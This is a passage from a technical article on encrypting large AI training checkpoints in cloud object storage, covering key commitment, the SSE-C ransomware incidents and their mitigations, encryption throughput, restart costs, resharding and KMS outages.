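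An outsider would find it hard to use this against an honestly written checkpoint, because decrypting with an unrelated key almost always produces noise and a wrong tag. The more plausible attacker is someone who can write the checkpoint. They could prepare a file that decrypts to harmless weights under one key and altered weights under another, show the harmless version to an evaluation team, and then swap the instruction file. The file format would have to tolerate large regions of meaningless data, since each version decrypts to noise under the other key.

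A signed manifest that lists only the hash of each encrypted shard doesn't catch the swap, because the shard hasn't changed. The manifest must include the instruction files too.

Key commitment fixes this by having the client store a short, non-secret value in the object's metadata to tie the ciphertext to one data key. The client then does not decrypt the object with any other key. This adds 56 bytes per object and, according to AWS, some processing time. AWS lists no workaround, so affected teams have to upgrade.

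AWS released the fix in two stages because older clients can't read objects encrypted with key commitment. A minor update can read the new objects but doesn't write them, and the next major version (4 for Java and Go) does both. A team should update every machine that reads checkpoints before the training job starts writing in the new format.

Upgrading in the middle of a training run can also leave the run unable to restart from its earlier checkpoints. By default, the new major versions decrypt only objects that have key commitment, so they reject checkpoints written before the upgrade. With `RequireEncryptAllowDecrypt`, the client encrypts new checkpoints with key commitment but can still decrypt those without it. The team can switch to the stricter default once it no longer needs the older checkpoints.

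### Ransomware that used SSE-C

SSE-C keeps the key out of permanent storage, which is also useful to an extortionist. In January 2025, the security company Halcyon reported that an attacker it called Codefinger had locked two organizations out of their own S3 data. Halcyon's *Abusing AWS Native Services* (2025) describes the method:

1. The attacker found leaked AWS credentials with permission to read and write objects.
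2. Using those credentials, the attacker had S3 encrypt the victims' objects again, with SSE-C and a key that only the attacker had.
3. The attacker set a rule to delete the objects within seven days and left a ransom note.

AWS couldn't recover the data because it hadn't kept the key. Its audit log contained only the HMAC.

Halcyon sells ransomware protection, but AWS confirmed the technique independently. In *Preventing unintended encryption of Amazon S3 objects*, AWS's incident response team reports large numbers of copy operations that overwrote objects with SSE-C versions. Both companies say the attackers used valid credentials and did not exploit a flaw in AWS. AWS also says its automatic defences had stopped a high percentage of attempts, but gives no numbers.

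Training checkpoints are a convenient target for this attack. A job that saves and restores checkpoints needs permission to write and read objects, the same permissions Codefinger looked for. S3 copies the objects internally, so the attacker doesn't have to download 14 TB and upload it again. Client-side encryption doesn't prevent this. The attacker can't read the checkpoint but can have S3 encrypt the ciphertext a second time, and the laboratory then can't recover the checkpoint with its own data key.

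AWS recommends short-term credentials, a policy that blocks SSE-C, and S3's versioning feature, which keeps the old version when someone overwrites an object. Versioning adds little cost when a job writes each checkpoint under a new name, but deleted checkpoints still take up space. AWS also suggests keeping copies of critical data in a different bucket, possibly in a different account. For the few checkpoints that a laboratory must not lose, a separate account is safer because credentials stolen from the training job don't work there.

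### The change of default in April 2026

AWS began turning off SSE-C on 6 April 2026 and finished in 37 regions that month. According to AWS's *Default SSE-C setting for new buckets FAQ*, it is now off for all new general purpose buckets except those in the Bahrain and UAE regions. AWS also turned it off for existing buckets in accounts that had no SSE-C objects. If an account had even one such object, all its existing buckets kept their old settings, so a forgotten test file may have left SSE-C available on every older bucket.

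A customer who wants SSE-C must enable it in each new bucket's encryption settings. Until then, uploads that use SSE-C fail with an "access denied" error. Training software that depends on SSE-C will therefore fail at its first save to a new bucket, which a test save before the run would catch. Replicating SSE-C objects into a bucket that blocks SSE-C also fails, which could leave a laboratory without the backup copies it expects. AWS's *Blocking or unblocking SSE-C for a general purpose bucket* confirms that objects already using SSE-C remain readable with their keys.

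AWS gives convenience and flexibility as its reasons. Its *Advanced notice* argues that customers can't easily share SSE-C data with other users or AWS services, because each of them must have the key. With SSE-KMS, customers can change access through policies without handing out keys, and can log each use. AWS also claims that SSE-C has had no practical security benefit since KMS launched in November 2014.

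This claim is convincing for customers who already trust AWS with their wrapping keys. It is less convincing for a laboratory that wants AWS to have no usable key between requests. But such a laboratory would get much stronger protection from client-side encryption with keys held outside AWS, which the announcement also suggests for needs that SSE-KMS can't meet.

AWS didn't mention ransomware in the announcement, although it had advised customers months earlier to block SSE-C for that reason. The new default makes a Codefinger-style attack harder, but it doesn't stop an attacker whose stolen credentials include permission to change a bucket's encryption settings, which a training job doesn't need.

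### CoreWeave, Google Cloud and Azure

CoreWeave's object storage also supports SSE-C. As at AWS, the service receives the unencrypted data and the key, encrypts the data and doesn't keep the key. To recognize the key later, CoreWeave stores an MD5 digest of it instead of a salted HMAC. Nobody can work out a random 256-bit key from this digest, but without a salt, objects encrypted with the same key have the same digest, so the digests reveal which objects share a key. If someone derived the key from a password, an attacker could also use the digest to test guesses at the password.

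CoreWeave lets customers write bucket policies that require SSE-C for every upload or only for certain paths. A policy can also restrict uploads to particular keys, identified by their digests. This restriction should also block the Codefinger method, because S3-style requests with the attacker's own key would fail unless the attacker could change the policy.

Replacing an SSE-C key on CoreWeave means downloading each object and uploading it again with a new key. For a 14 TB checkpoint, that is 28 TB of traffic. Envelope encryption would need only new wrapped keys. CoreWeave suggests keeping SSE-C keys in environment variables or a secrets manager. The secrets manager is a better choice for training because the storage credentials are often in environment variables too.

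Google Cloud Storage's customer-supplied encryption keys and Azure Blob Storage's customer-provided keys work like SSE-C. The customer sends the key with the request, and the provider's servers encrypt or decrypt the data and then discard the key. The provider still handles the readable weights and the key together, so moving a checkpoint from S3 to either service doesn't change the basic exposure. Google and Azure also offer an equivalent of SSE-KMS, in which the servers encrypt the data using wrapping keys that the customer controls in the provider's key management service.

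## The cost in write bandwidth

Encryption is one more stage on the way from the GPU to storage, and whether it slows a save depends on the speed of the other stages. The shard moves from GPU memory to main memory, through the cipher, over the network and into storage, and the software may copy it again within main memory along the way. If the job works in chunks, these stages run at the same time, so the network can send chunk 40 while a processor core encrypts chunk 41. The save then takes about as long as its slowest stage:

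save time ≈ the largest value of (data ÷ rate) among the stages.

If every stage instead waits for the previous one to finish the whole shard, the times add up.

The next table applies this to the 14 TB example, using calculated rather than measured times. The encryption and copying rates come from the profile of one tensor of about 300 MiB in the CryptoTensors experiment. Zhu and colleagues don't name the processor or state how many threads they used, so the table treats each rate as the rate of a whole node.

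| Stage | Rate | Case A, 13.7 GB per node | Case B, 219 GB per node |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU to main memory, one link | 25 GB/s | 0.5 s | 9 s |
| Encryption | 6.8 GB/s | 2 s | 32 s |
| One extra copy in main memory | 1.9 GB/s | 7 s | 116 s |
| Network adapter | 12.5 GB/s | 1 s | 18 s |
| Shared storage | 233 GB/s for the cluster | 60 s | 60 s |

If the stages overlap, encryption adds no time to the save in case A, because writing to storage is by far the slowest stage. In case B, the 32 seconds of encryption also fit within the 60 seconds of writing to storage. The extra copy does not fit, and it alone lengthens the save to almost two minutes.

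Without any overlap, case A takes about 70 seconds and case B about 217. These totals count sending and storing as one step because storage accepts data while the node sends it. A library that encrypts a whole file before returning any ciphertext prevents encryption from overlapping with sending. At 6.8 GB/s, encrypting a 27 GB file this way delays the first byte sent by four seconds, compared with less than a millisecond for a 4 MiB chunk.

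The 116 seconds are close to a worst case. If the measured rate is for a single thread and all eight processes on the node copy their own shards at once, the copy could take about 15 seconds. Whether case B meets its target depends on the actual copy time, so a team would need to measure it on its own nodes.

### How fast one core encrypts

Modern server processors have instructions for AES, and recent ones can apply them to several blocks at a time. BoringSSL's *Add VAES and VPCLMULQDQ accelerated AES-GCM*, a change to Google's cryptography library, reports AES-256-GCM speeds for the new code and the code it replaced. It doesn't give the thread count, but the rates are plausible for one core. The AES-XTS rows come from Eric Biggers, a Linux kernel developer who also wrote the new AES-GCM code. The last column is calculated.

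| Processor | Cipher | New code | Replaced code | Case B node on one core, new code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD Genoa | AES-256-GCM | 10.1 GB/s | 4.2 GB/s | 22 s |
| Intel Sapphire Rapids | AES-256-GCM | 12.7 GB/s | 4.8 GB/s | 17 s |
| Intel Emerald Rapids | AES-256-GCM | 14.0 GB/s | 5.2 GB/s | 16 s |
| AMD Zen 5, desktop version | AES-256-GCM | 26.4 GB/s | 7.2 GB/s | 8 s |
| Intel Emerald Rapids | AES-256-XTS | 16.2 GB/s | Not given | 14 s |
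| AMD Turin (Zen 5 server) | AES-128-XTS | 35.2 GB/s | Not given | 6 s |

Biggers (2025) states that the Turin figure is for a single thread. The figure is for AES with a 128-bit key, which needs 10 rounds per block. A 256-bit key needs 14, so encrypting a checkpoint with AES-256 might run at about 25 GB/s in the worst case.

One core on any of these processors could encrypt a case B node's data within the 60 seconds. Even the old code on Genoa would take 52 seconds. Updating the library is still worthwhile because the new code is 2.4 to 3.7 times as fast on the same chips.

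These rates are for the cipher alone. Such benchmarks usually encrypt the same small buffer repeatedly, so the data stays in the processor's cache, but a checkpoint is read from main memory. The 6.8 GB/s from CryptoTensors, measured on a tensor too large for most caches, may be a better guide for planning. Multiple cores also share memory bandwidth and often run at a lower clock speed, so eight cores will give somewhat less than eight times the rate of one.

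The GCM rates are for 16 KiB messages. Shorter messages are slower because every call adds a fixed overhead. On Emerald Rapids, BoringSSL reached 11.8 GB/s with 4,096-byte messages, 4.9 GB/s with 512-byte messages and 0.36 GB/s with 16-byte messages. With chunks of 64 KiB or 4 MiB, the overhead hardly affects the rate.

Many new training clusters use Arm processors, for which these figures are of little use. The fastest Arm chip in Biggers's tests was a Qualcomm mobile processor, which encrypted 4.3 GB/s with AES-256-XTS. A server chip may well be faster, but a laboratory with Arm nodes has to run its own test.

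#### Separate encryption hardware

Some processors include a separate encryption engine, such as Intel's QuickAssist, to take work off the cores, but the results for file encryption are poor. In a kernel patch archived by syzbot, the Linux kernel's automatic testing service, Biggers reports 289 MB/s for QuickAssist on the Emerald Rapids server where one core reached 16,171 MB/s. Sending a 4,096-byte page to the engine and waiting for the result takes far longer than encrypting it on the core. He also lists drivers that encrypted data incorrectly, and the patch stops fscrypt from using this kind of hardware.

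The test sent one page at a time, which suits fscrypt but left the engine idle most of the time. A training job that submits many 4 MiB chunks at once would probably get much higher throughput from it. There is little reason to try, though, when two or three ordinary CPU cores are enough.

### When the software is slower than the cipher

A poor implementation of AES can be much slower. *Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao and colleagues, 2025) tested AES on the KV cache, the intermediate results that a language model keeps while it generates text. Its AES baseline, a serial PyTorch implementation without custom GPU code, took 3,020.9 milliseconds per gigabyte, or about 0.33 GB/s, and the paper calls this overhead prohibitive. One Emerald Rapids core running the new BoringSSL code is 42 times as fast and would take about 72 milliseconds per gigabyte.

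A case B node that encrypts in one stream at 0.33 GB/s would need 11 minutes for its 219 GB. That is longer than the 9.3 minutes between checkpoints on a cluster of 16,000 accelerators, so the job would fall further behind with every save. A cipher written in Python on top of a tensor library is therefore too slow for large checkpoints, even if it works well in a small test.

Memory handling is a less obvious problem. CryptoTensors copies data at 1.9 GB/s, which is slow for main memory. It makes the copy in newly allocated memory, and 300 MiB takes up about 76,000 pages, which the operating system normally has to provide and clear before the program can fill them. This work probably accounts for much of the copying time. Lustre's encryption had a similar problem until Whamcloud kept a pool of pages ready for reuse. A checkpoint writer can likewise reuse a few buffers per thread, allocated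 once at the start of the run.

Queues can reduce bandwidth even more. In *Speeding up Linux disk encryption* (2020), Cloudflare engineers tested Linux's standard disk encryption on a disk simulated in memory. Without encryption, the disk read and wrote at 1,126 MB/s in each direction. With encryption, it dropped to 147 MB/s, although the cipher alone ran at around 1,800 MiB/s. The engineers roughly calculated that encrypting and writing strictly in turn would give 696 MB/s, more than twice the 294 MB/s they measured for reads and writes combined. They found that a write request could wait in up to four queues and suspected that these caused the delay.

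The measurements are six years old and used small 4 KiB requests, so the numbers don't apply to checkpoints. A team with a slow encrypted save should still use the same method, timing the cipher by itself first and, if it is fast enough, looking for copies and queues before buying more processors.

File layout can also slow the write. Direct I/O usually requires offsets and lengths that are multiples of a block size, often 4,096 bytes. If the job puts a 16-byte tag after every chunk, later chunks lose their alignment, and the software has to copy the data into aligned buffers or use the slower buffered path. Keeping the tags in a separate table avoids this and lets the job combine several encrypted chunks into one large write.

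### Applying Lustre's 5 to 10 percent

Whamcloud measured a 5 to 10 percent loss of speed for large writes with encryption. At that loss, a save that takes 60 seconds without encryption would take 63 to 67 seconds (60 ÷ 0.95 and 60 ÷ 0.90). With the 30 to 35 percent loss of the first version, it would take 86 to 92 seconds. To finish in 60 seconds despite a 5 to 10 percent loss, the system needs an unencrypted rate of 246 to 259 GB/s instead of 233.

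This arithmetic applies the loss to the whole save, which is probably too pessimistic for case A. Whamcloud tested one client writing as fast as it could, so any extra work reduced its speed. A case A node has to write only 0.23 GB/s. Its Lustre client has plenty of time to encrypt while it waits for the servers, so the save may take no longer than it would without encryption. In case B, each client writes 3.6 GB/s, and the slowdown depends on how close that is to the client's limit.

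### What current storage systems can take

Faster storage shortens checkpoint writes, which leaves less time to overlap encryption with them. The latest round of the MLPerf Storage benchmark, published in September 2026, has the best recent figures for checkpoint writes. Vendors submitted the figures, and MLCommons audited them.

The fastest entry, from Everpure, wrote 877.5 GiB/s. According to StorageReview, it saved the checkpoint of a model with 1.25 trillion parameters from 1,024 simulated accelerators in 17.74 seconds. At the same rate, writing the 14 TB example would take 15 seconds. Each of Case B's nodes would then have to encrypt 14.7 GB/s, which takes two Genoa cores at BoringSSL's rate. The 32 seconds implied by the CryptoTensors profile would no longer fit within the 15-second write.

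Object storage is slower in this round, the first to support S3 access, according to StorageNewsletter's *MLCommons Releases New MLPerf Storage v3.0 Benchmark Results*. The cloud provider Nebius lists 2.81 GiB/s for checkpoint writes from one client and 19.46 GiB/s from eight in its *MLPerf® Storage v3.0 results*. The table compares three entries by the load on each client. Its last three columns are calculated. The core counts use Genoa's 10.1 GB/s for AES-GCM, and the copy counts use the 1.9 GB/s from CryptoTensors.

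| System | Write rate | Clients | Rate per client | Cores needed to encrypt | Copying threads needed for one extra copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Managed Lustre | 642.2 GiB/s | 128 | 5.4 GB/s | 1 | 3 |
| YanRongTech F9000X | 313.7 GiB/s | 8 | 42 GB/s | 5 | 23 |
| Nebius, object storage | 19.46 GiB/s | 8 | 2.6 GB/s | 1 | 2 |

The second system has the smallest margin for error, even though its total rate is half of Azure's. Each of its clients sends 42 GB/s, so one unnecessary copy could occupy 23 cores. Client-side encryption is hardest with a few very fast clients and easiest when a large cluster spreads the checkpoint over all its nodes.

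Uploads to object storage normally use TLS, which already encrypts every byte on the node, often with AES-GCM. Encrypting the checkpoint first roughly doubles the encryption work, but at 2.6 GB/s per client, one core could still handle both passes.

The benchmark starts with the model's state already in main memory, as MLCommons explains, so it doesn't include the copy from the GPU. It also replaces the model's computation with calibrated waiting time, according to NVIDIA (2026), so saves don't compete with real training. A client in a training cluster may therefore write more slowly than these entries suggest, which would give encryption more time.

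MLCommons counts a save as complete only when the last process has finished, and the same is true of a real checkpoint, so one slow node can delay the whole save. If 63 nodes finish encrypting in 20 seconds and the last takes 90 because other software is using its cores, the checkpoint takes 90 seconds. Average encryption speed across the cluster can hide a slow node, so a team should record the slowest node at every save.

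### Encrypting while training continues

With synchronous saving, training stops until the checkpoint is in storage, so the GPUs are idle for any extra time that encryption takes. With asynchronous saving, training stops only for the copy to main memory. Encryption happens after that copy, so it doesn't directly add to the stall. In case B, the copy takes 9 seconds over a single link, or just over one second if each of the eight GPUs has its own link.

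Some systems shorten even this stall. DataStates-LLM lets the next training iteration begin before a full copy exists, because the weights stay the same until the optimizer updates them at the end of the iteration. Maurya and colleagues also warn that older asynchronous designs that process a node's shards one after another can become slower than a synchronous save. An encryption step that handles one shard at a time would add to that delay.

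The encrypted write still has to finish before the next checkpoint is due. Case B saves every 9.3 minutes, which leaves plenty of time even if encryption and the slow extra copy take 148 seconds in sequence before a 60-second write. On a cluster of 100,000 accelerators that saves every 1.5 minutes, the same software would not finish in time. The job would have to skip checkpoints, stop training until the backlog clears, or hold two snapshots in memory, which would take 438 GB per node in case B.

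#### Cores and memory bandwidth

The background threads share the node with the programs that read and prepare training data. If encryption delays these programs, the GPUs wait for their next batch, and training slows without any change in the recorded stall time.

Encryption adds little load on average. At 10.1 GB/s per core, a case B node needs 22 seconds of one core's time per save, or about 4 percent of one core when spread over 9.3 minutes. The risk is the burst after each snapshot, especially if an encryption library starts one thread for every core. A fixed pool of two to four threads would be enough for case B and leave the remaining cores for the data loaders.

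Encryption also uses memory bandwidth, since the processor reads the plaintext and writes the ciphertext. At 3.6 GB/s, that adds about 7 GB/s of memory traffic, and one extra copy adds another 7. Current two-socket servers have several hundred gigabytes per second available, so the extra traffic should have little effect in case B. A client that sends 42 GB/s would have 84 GB/s of extra traffic from encryption alone, or 168 with the copy, and that could well slow the data loaders.

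If the checkpoint doesn't have to reach shared storage within a minute, the job can slow the background write. Spreading case B's save over five minutes lowers the encryption rate to 0.73 GB/s per node. But the newest checkpoint then stays incomplete for longer, so a crash during those five minutes sends the run back to the previous one.

#### Saving to local disks first

*Optimizing Checkpoint Bandwidth for LLM Training*, by the storage vendor VAST Data, describes another way to reduce the load on shared storage. The job saves checkpoints often to disks inside the nodes and copies only some of them to shared storage, at a lower, fixed frequency. VAST argues that local copies survive most crashes, citing a finding by Meta's Llama team that whole-node failures were only 5 percent of the total.

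Under this arrangement, a job that encrypts only what it sends to shared storage has several minutes for the work but leaves readable checkpoints on the local disks. If it encrypts before the local write, it has to encrypt as fast as those disks can write. If a case B node could write its 219 GB locally in 10 seconds, it would need to encrypt 22 GB/s, which would occupy three Genoa cores for the duration of the write. The node can later send the same ciphertext to shared storage, so it encrypts each checkpoint only once. Encrypting before the local write is the better choice unless the node has very few cores to spare.

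Some processors have inline encryption hardware, which encrypts data on its way to a local drive without occupying a core. The patch archived by syzbot describes inline hardware as working well, unlike the separate engines. However, it is mostly found in mobile chips, and fscrypt can use it only with the ext4 and f2fs file systems. It would protect the local copy on a suitable node, but the job would have to decrypt that copy and re-encrypt it for shared storage.

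### Compression has to come first

Storage systems can't compress encrypted checkpoints because compression relies on patterns, and good ciphertext has none. Deduplication, which stores identical blocks only once, fails because the same weights produce different ciphertext under a new key or nonce.

The loss depends on how well the checkpoint would have compressed. With the 22 percent saving from PyTorch and IBM's test, the 14 TB example would have compressed to 10.9 TB, so encryption raises the space needed by 28 percent. Encryption doesn't change the amount of data sent over the network, because the storage system compresses data after the transfer.

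If the job compresses before it encrypts, it recovers the space savings and has less data to encrypt and send. At 233 GB/s, a checkpoint compressed to 10.9 TB takes 47 seconds to write instead of 60. But compression adds a stage to the pipeline, and it is usually much slower per core than AES. It lengthened PyTorch and IBM's saves even with eight threads per process. Compression therefore speeds up saves only when the network or storage is the slowest stage and the node has many idle cores. For checkpoints that a laboratory keeps for months, it may be worthwhile for the space alone.

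Compressed chunks vary in length, so the reader of an encrypted file can't calculate where a chunk starts and needs an index. The lengths also remain visible after encryption, and an observer can infer from them how compressible each part of the checkpoint is. For model weights this is probably a minor leak, though it could reveal which tensors are mostly zeros.

Deduplication is a smaller loss for most training runs, because few blocks stay the same from one save to the next. It matters more for fine-tuning with frozen layers, where large parts of every checkpoint are the same. The job can instead save the frozen layers once and refer to them in later checkpoints, which also avoids encrypting and sending them again.

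Another method, convergent encryption, derives each block's key from the block's own contents. Identical blocks then produce identical ciphertext, so the storage system can deduplicate them without being able to read them. But the storage operator can see which blocks stay the same, and anyone with a copy of a public model could check whether a fine-tuned checkpoint contains that model's weights. Saving frozen layers once is simpler and reveals less.

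### Direct transfer from the GPU to storage

GPUDirect Storage bypasses main memory, so a team that wants client-side encryption has to give up the direct path or encrypt the checkpoint on the GPU.

Giving up the direct path is usually only a small loss when saving. A direct write keeps the state in GPU memory until it has been written to storage, so training must either wait or set aside enough GPU memory for a second copy. In the example, the write takes 60 seconds. Copying to main memory takes 9 seconds or less in case B, after which training can continue. The direct path would shorten the stall only if writing to storage were faster than copying to main memory. Even with a single link per node, the 64 nodes of case B can together copy 1.6 TB/s to main memory, while the fastest MLPerf entry writes at a little over half that rate.

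Direct transfer bypasses the node's memory, which could help on a node with little spare memory bandwidth or too little memory to hold a 219 GB snapshot.

Encrypting on the GPU would allow a direct transfer of ciphertext. GPUs have very high memory bandwidth, and AES-GCM is easy to parallelize. However, encryption would take computing time from training and require ciphertext buffers on the GPU. The 0.33 GB/s that Luo and colleagues measured is a poor basis for estimating the speed, since they used no code written specifically for the GPU. To keep up in case B, each of the 512 GPUs would have to encrypt only 0.46 GB/s. Even a moderately efficient GPU implementation should manage that, but a team would need to test it during a real training job, with encryption and training running on the same GPU.

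## The cost in restart time

All of a job's GPUs are idle while it restarts. Asynchronous saving moves encryption into the background, but the weights must be decrypted before training can resume. Loading is the longer wait even without encryption. Gaffney and colleagues tested a model with 405 billion parameters on 64 GPUs. With Orbax, saving blocked training for a median of 12.8 seconds, and loading took 117.2 seconds. With PyTorch's DCP, the times were 7.9 and 169.5 seconds. Orbax also makes every process wait until all of them have their arrays, so one node that decrypts slowly delays the whole cluster.

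### A restart in order

The times below are for case B, in which each of 64 nodes loads 219 GB. They are calculated from the rates in the previous section, assuming that storage reads as fast as it writes.

1. The scheduler replaces the failed node, starts the processes and gives the job a short-lived credential for the KMS.
2. One process looks up the latest step in the record outside the storage, then checks the manifest's signature. It has the KMS unwrap the checkpoint's data key and passes the key, or shard keys derived from it, to the other processes. With only one call, this should take well under a second.
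3. The nodes read the ciphertext, which takes 60 seconds.
4. The processors check each chunk's tag and decrypt the chunk. This takes 32 seconds at the CryptoTensors rate of 6.8 GB/s.
5. The nodes copy the weights and optimizer state to the GPUs, which takes 9 seconds over a single link per node.

If reading, decrypting and copying overlap, loading takes about 60 seconds and encryption adds almost nothing. If each step waits for the previous one, loading takes 101 seconds, 32 of them because of encryption. Faster storage, at 700 GB/s, cuts reading to 20 seconds, which makes decryption the slowest step unless the node uses more cores for it.

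Checking the manifest's hashes can take longer than decrypting. SHA-256, a common hash function, runs at roughly 2 GB/s per core on processors with dedicated instructions for it, so one core would take almost two minutes to hash 219 GB, and eight cores would take about 14 seconds.

In a large cluster, these steps are a small part of the restart. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that restarting a job of that size at Meta takes up to 10 minutes. Finding replacement GPUs can take five minutes if none are on standby. Setting up NCCL, NVIDIA's library for communication between GPUs, takes about 200 seconds on 98,000 GPUs, compared with 17 seconds on 16,000. The first training step then takes several minutes instead of the usual 20 seconds. Meta uses its own faster version of NCCL. *FFTrainer* (2025) cites a setup time of 1,000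 seconds for only 2,048 GPUs.

A job could probably overlap much of the decryption with this setup. Once a process has its rank in the job, it can determine which shards it needs, and its CPU threads could read and decrypt them while NCCL connects the GPUs. Most training code would need reorganizing first, because it loads the checkpoint only after compiling the model.

Loading can also be slow for reasons unrelated to encryption. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) analyzes a 60-node training run whose restarts spent an average of 33 minutes loading the checkpoint and training data. The nodes used only 21.5 percent of the storage system's maximum read bandwidth, and read requests spent more than half their time in queues. In all 20 restarts, throughput fell towards the end, which is consistent with a few processes still loading the last shards. Each node loaded about 200 GB. Decrypting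 that much data at 6.8 GB/s would take 29 seconds, so a team with such a cluster would save far more time by reducing the queueing than by speeding up AES.

Lablup also found that some restarts reused data that an earlier session had left in the page cache. With Lustre's encryption, cached pages are already decrypted, so a restart on the same node can skip decryption as long as the directory stays unlocked. If the training job does its own encryption, the cache holds ciphertext and the new processes have to decrypt it again.

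### Reading more than a process needs

After resharding, a process often needs parts of several old shards, and with one tag per file it has to read each shard in full. This extra reading is called read amplification.

Suppose 512 processes each wrote one 27 GB file of case B's checkpoint, and the run resumes on 384 processes. If the state is divided into equal consecutive parts, each process needs 36.5 GB, which spans two of the old files.

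| Calculated for the restart on 384 processes | One tag per file | 4 MiB chunks |
|---|---|---|
| Data read per process | 54.7 GB | 36.5 GB |
| Data read by the whole job | 21 TB | 14 TB |
| Reading time at 233 GB/s | 90 s | 60 s |
| Decryption time per node at 6.8 GB/s | 64 s | 43 s |

With chunks, each process reads at most about 8 MB more than it needs, at the two ends of its range. The difference is much larger for small slices, such as the 100 MiB reads discussed earlier.

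If a signed manifest has only one hash per file, a process must read the whole file to verify any part of it, even if the job encrypts in chunks. The manifest therefore needs either the finer hashes that ranged reads from S3 also require or the root of a hash tree, so that a process can check chunks individually.

Chunks of consecutive bytes don't help with every kind of resharding. Files usually store a matrix row by row. If a row takes 32 KiB and a process needs a quarter of every row, the data it needs is spread through the file in 8 KiB pieces. Every 4 MiB chunk contains some of those pieces, so the process still reads four times as much as it needs.

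Orbax avoids this by dividing each array into rectangular blocks. In an example from Gaffney and colleagues, 64 devices save an array as a grid of 16 by 4 blocks. If the same devices later divide the array into 64 horizontal strips, each strip crosses four of the old blocks and needs only a quarter of each, so the devices throw away three quarters of what they read. If the original job had stored each block as four smaller ones, every strip would match four small blocks exactly.

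They also measured the effect without encryption, aiming for blocks of at most 32 MiB.

| Model and number of devices | Loading with small blocks | Loading with whole shards |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 128 to 128 | 13.4 s | 45.2 s |
| 70 billion parameters, 128 to 32 | 14.4 s | 34.4 s |
| 8 billion parameters, 16 to 16 | 3.6 s | 20.4 s |
| 8 billion parameters, 16 to 4 | 10.9 s | 21.1 s |

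Encryption would make the slow cases slower, because the job would have to decrypt the unwanted data before discarding it. A training job that does its own encryption should therefore encrypt and authenticate each small block separately. The job has to choose the block size when it saves the checkpoint, before anyone knows which layout a later run will need.

### One replica decrypting for the others

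Because data-parallel replicas are identical, many nodes need the same data at a restart. For example, a cluster of 1,024 nodes might hold 16 replicas of the 14 TB state, each spread across 64 nodes. If every replica loads the checkpoint from storage, the storage must deliver 224 TB, which takes 16 minutes at 233 GB/s. If one replica loads it and broadcasts it to the others, the storage delivers 14 TB in one minute, and the broadcast takes additional time.

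Gaffney and colleagues compared the two methods for a 70-billion-parameter model, with 64 machines per replica and no encryption.

| Replicas | One loads and broadcasts | Every replica loads |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35 s | 28 s |
| 4 | 33 s | 52 s |
| 16 | 38 s | 156 s |
| 32 | 47 s | 231 s |

With two replicas, broadcasting took longer than the duplicate reads it replaced. The test used ordinary cloud machines without accelerators and a largely unproven communication library. Gaffney and colleagues expect broadcasting to have a larger advantage on real training hardware.

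Broadcasting doesn't shorten decryption, because each node of the loading replica still has to decrypt 219 GB, as much as if every replica loaded the checkpoint separately. Decryption is faster when the replicas share the work. *ByteCheckpoint* (2024) describes a checkpointing system with automatic resharding that divides the loading among processes so that replicas don't all load the same data. If all 1,024 nodes take an equal share, each decrypts 13.7 GB in 2 seconds and then exchanges the results with the others.

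Nodes that receive decrypted data don't need a data key, so broadcasting also reduces the number of KMS calls if each process would otherwise unwrap its own key. However, the decrypted weights cross the network between GPUs, which is often unencrypted. The loading replica could instead broadcast the ciphertext and let every node decrypt it. This need not take longer, because all the replicas would decrypt at the same time. But every node would need the key, and the data would have to travel between the nodes' main memories before reaching the GPUs.

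### When the KMS is unavailable

A job that can't reach its KMS can't unwrap the data key, so it can't restart from an encrypted checkpoint unless it has another way to get the key. The same happens if the cloud's identity service fails, because the job then can't authenticate to the KMS.

Both kinds of failure occurred in 2025 and 2026. The providers' own reports are AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), Azure (2026) and Google Cloud (2026). Two other sources are shorter and less direct. IsDown (2026) republishes providers' status messages, and ByteHR's *Azure Key Vault Service Incident* (2026) comes from the status page of a company that uses Azure.

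| Start | Provider and region | Duration | What failed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 October 2025 | AWS, Northern Virginia | Two periods of 88 minutes | Service that issues temporary credentials | AWS |
| 7 January 2026 | OVHcloud, Sydney | 3 hours | KMS | IsDown |
| 3 February 2026 | Azure, East US and West US | 6 hours | Identity tokens | Azure |
| 7 February 2026 | Azure, West US | 20 hours for the whole incident | Key Vault, intermittently, and storage | Azure |
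| 20 August 2026 | Google Cloud, Oregon | 2 hours 22 minutes | KMS, access management, storage and computing | Google Cloud |
| 25 August 2026 | Azure, Southeast Asia | 1 hour 48 minutes | Key Vault | ByteHR |

Most of these incidents caused errors and delays rather than a complete stop, so a job that kept retrying might have got its key. Encryption also didn't cause all the downtime. In Oregon, storage and computing failed along with the KMS, so an unencrypted job could have had trouble restarting too. AWS doesn't list its KMS among the services affected in Northern Virginia, where machines that were already running stayed healthy but launching new ones failed for hours. The incidents in Sydney and Southeast Asia are clearer examples of the risk that encryption adds, because the published notices list only the key service.

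An outage matters only if the job needs to restart during it. If failures are random and occur every three hours on average, the chance of at least one during an outage of 2 hours and 22 minutes is about 55 percent. If no key requests succeed until the outage ends, the expected idle time is 44 minutes.

Saving is also affected if the job requests a new data key for every checkpoint. The job can continue training, but a later crash then loses more work. To avoid this, the job can keep the last checkpoint key in memory and derive new shard keys from it with a fresh random value.

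#### Keeping the key, using a second region or keeping local copies

The simplest remedy is to keep the current checkpoint's key in the memory of a launcher that survives a crash of the training processes. The job can then restart without the KMS. A cache that expires after five minutes is little help in a two-hour outage, so the launcher has to keep the key until the next checkpoint replaces it. An administrator who revokes access at the KMS must also stop the launcher.

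A wrapping key in a second region protects against longer outages. At each save, the job can wrap the data key under two wrapping keys in different regions and store both wrapped copies with the checkpoint. This takes one extra KMS call and a few hundred bytes. Google Cloud's other regions were unaffected in August, so a second copy would have worked if the job's credentials were also valid there. The team must then disable both wrapping keys to revoke access, and destroy both to make the checkpoint unreadable.

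The second region helps only if the same failure doesn't also take it down. In February, automatic retries overloaded Azure's identity service in East US, and rerouting them to West US overloaded that region too. Another company's key service may also depend on the failed region. CipherStash's *Ongoing ZeroKMS availability issues in us-east-1* (2025) reports that the company's key service had trouble creating and retrieving keys during the AWS outage because it ran in the same region. Even keeping wrapping keys outside the cloud may not help. Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident*, a copy of a notice about Google's us-east1 region, lists both the KMS and the connection to external key managers among the affected products.

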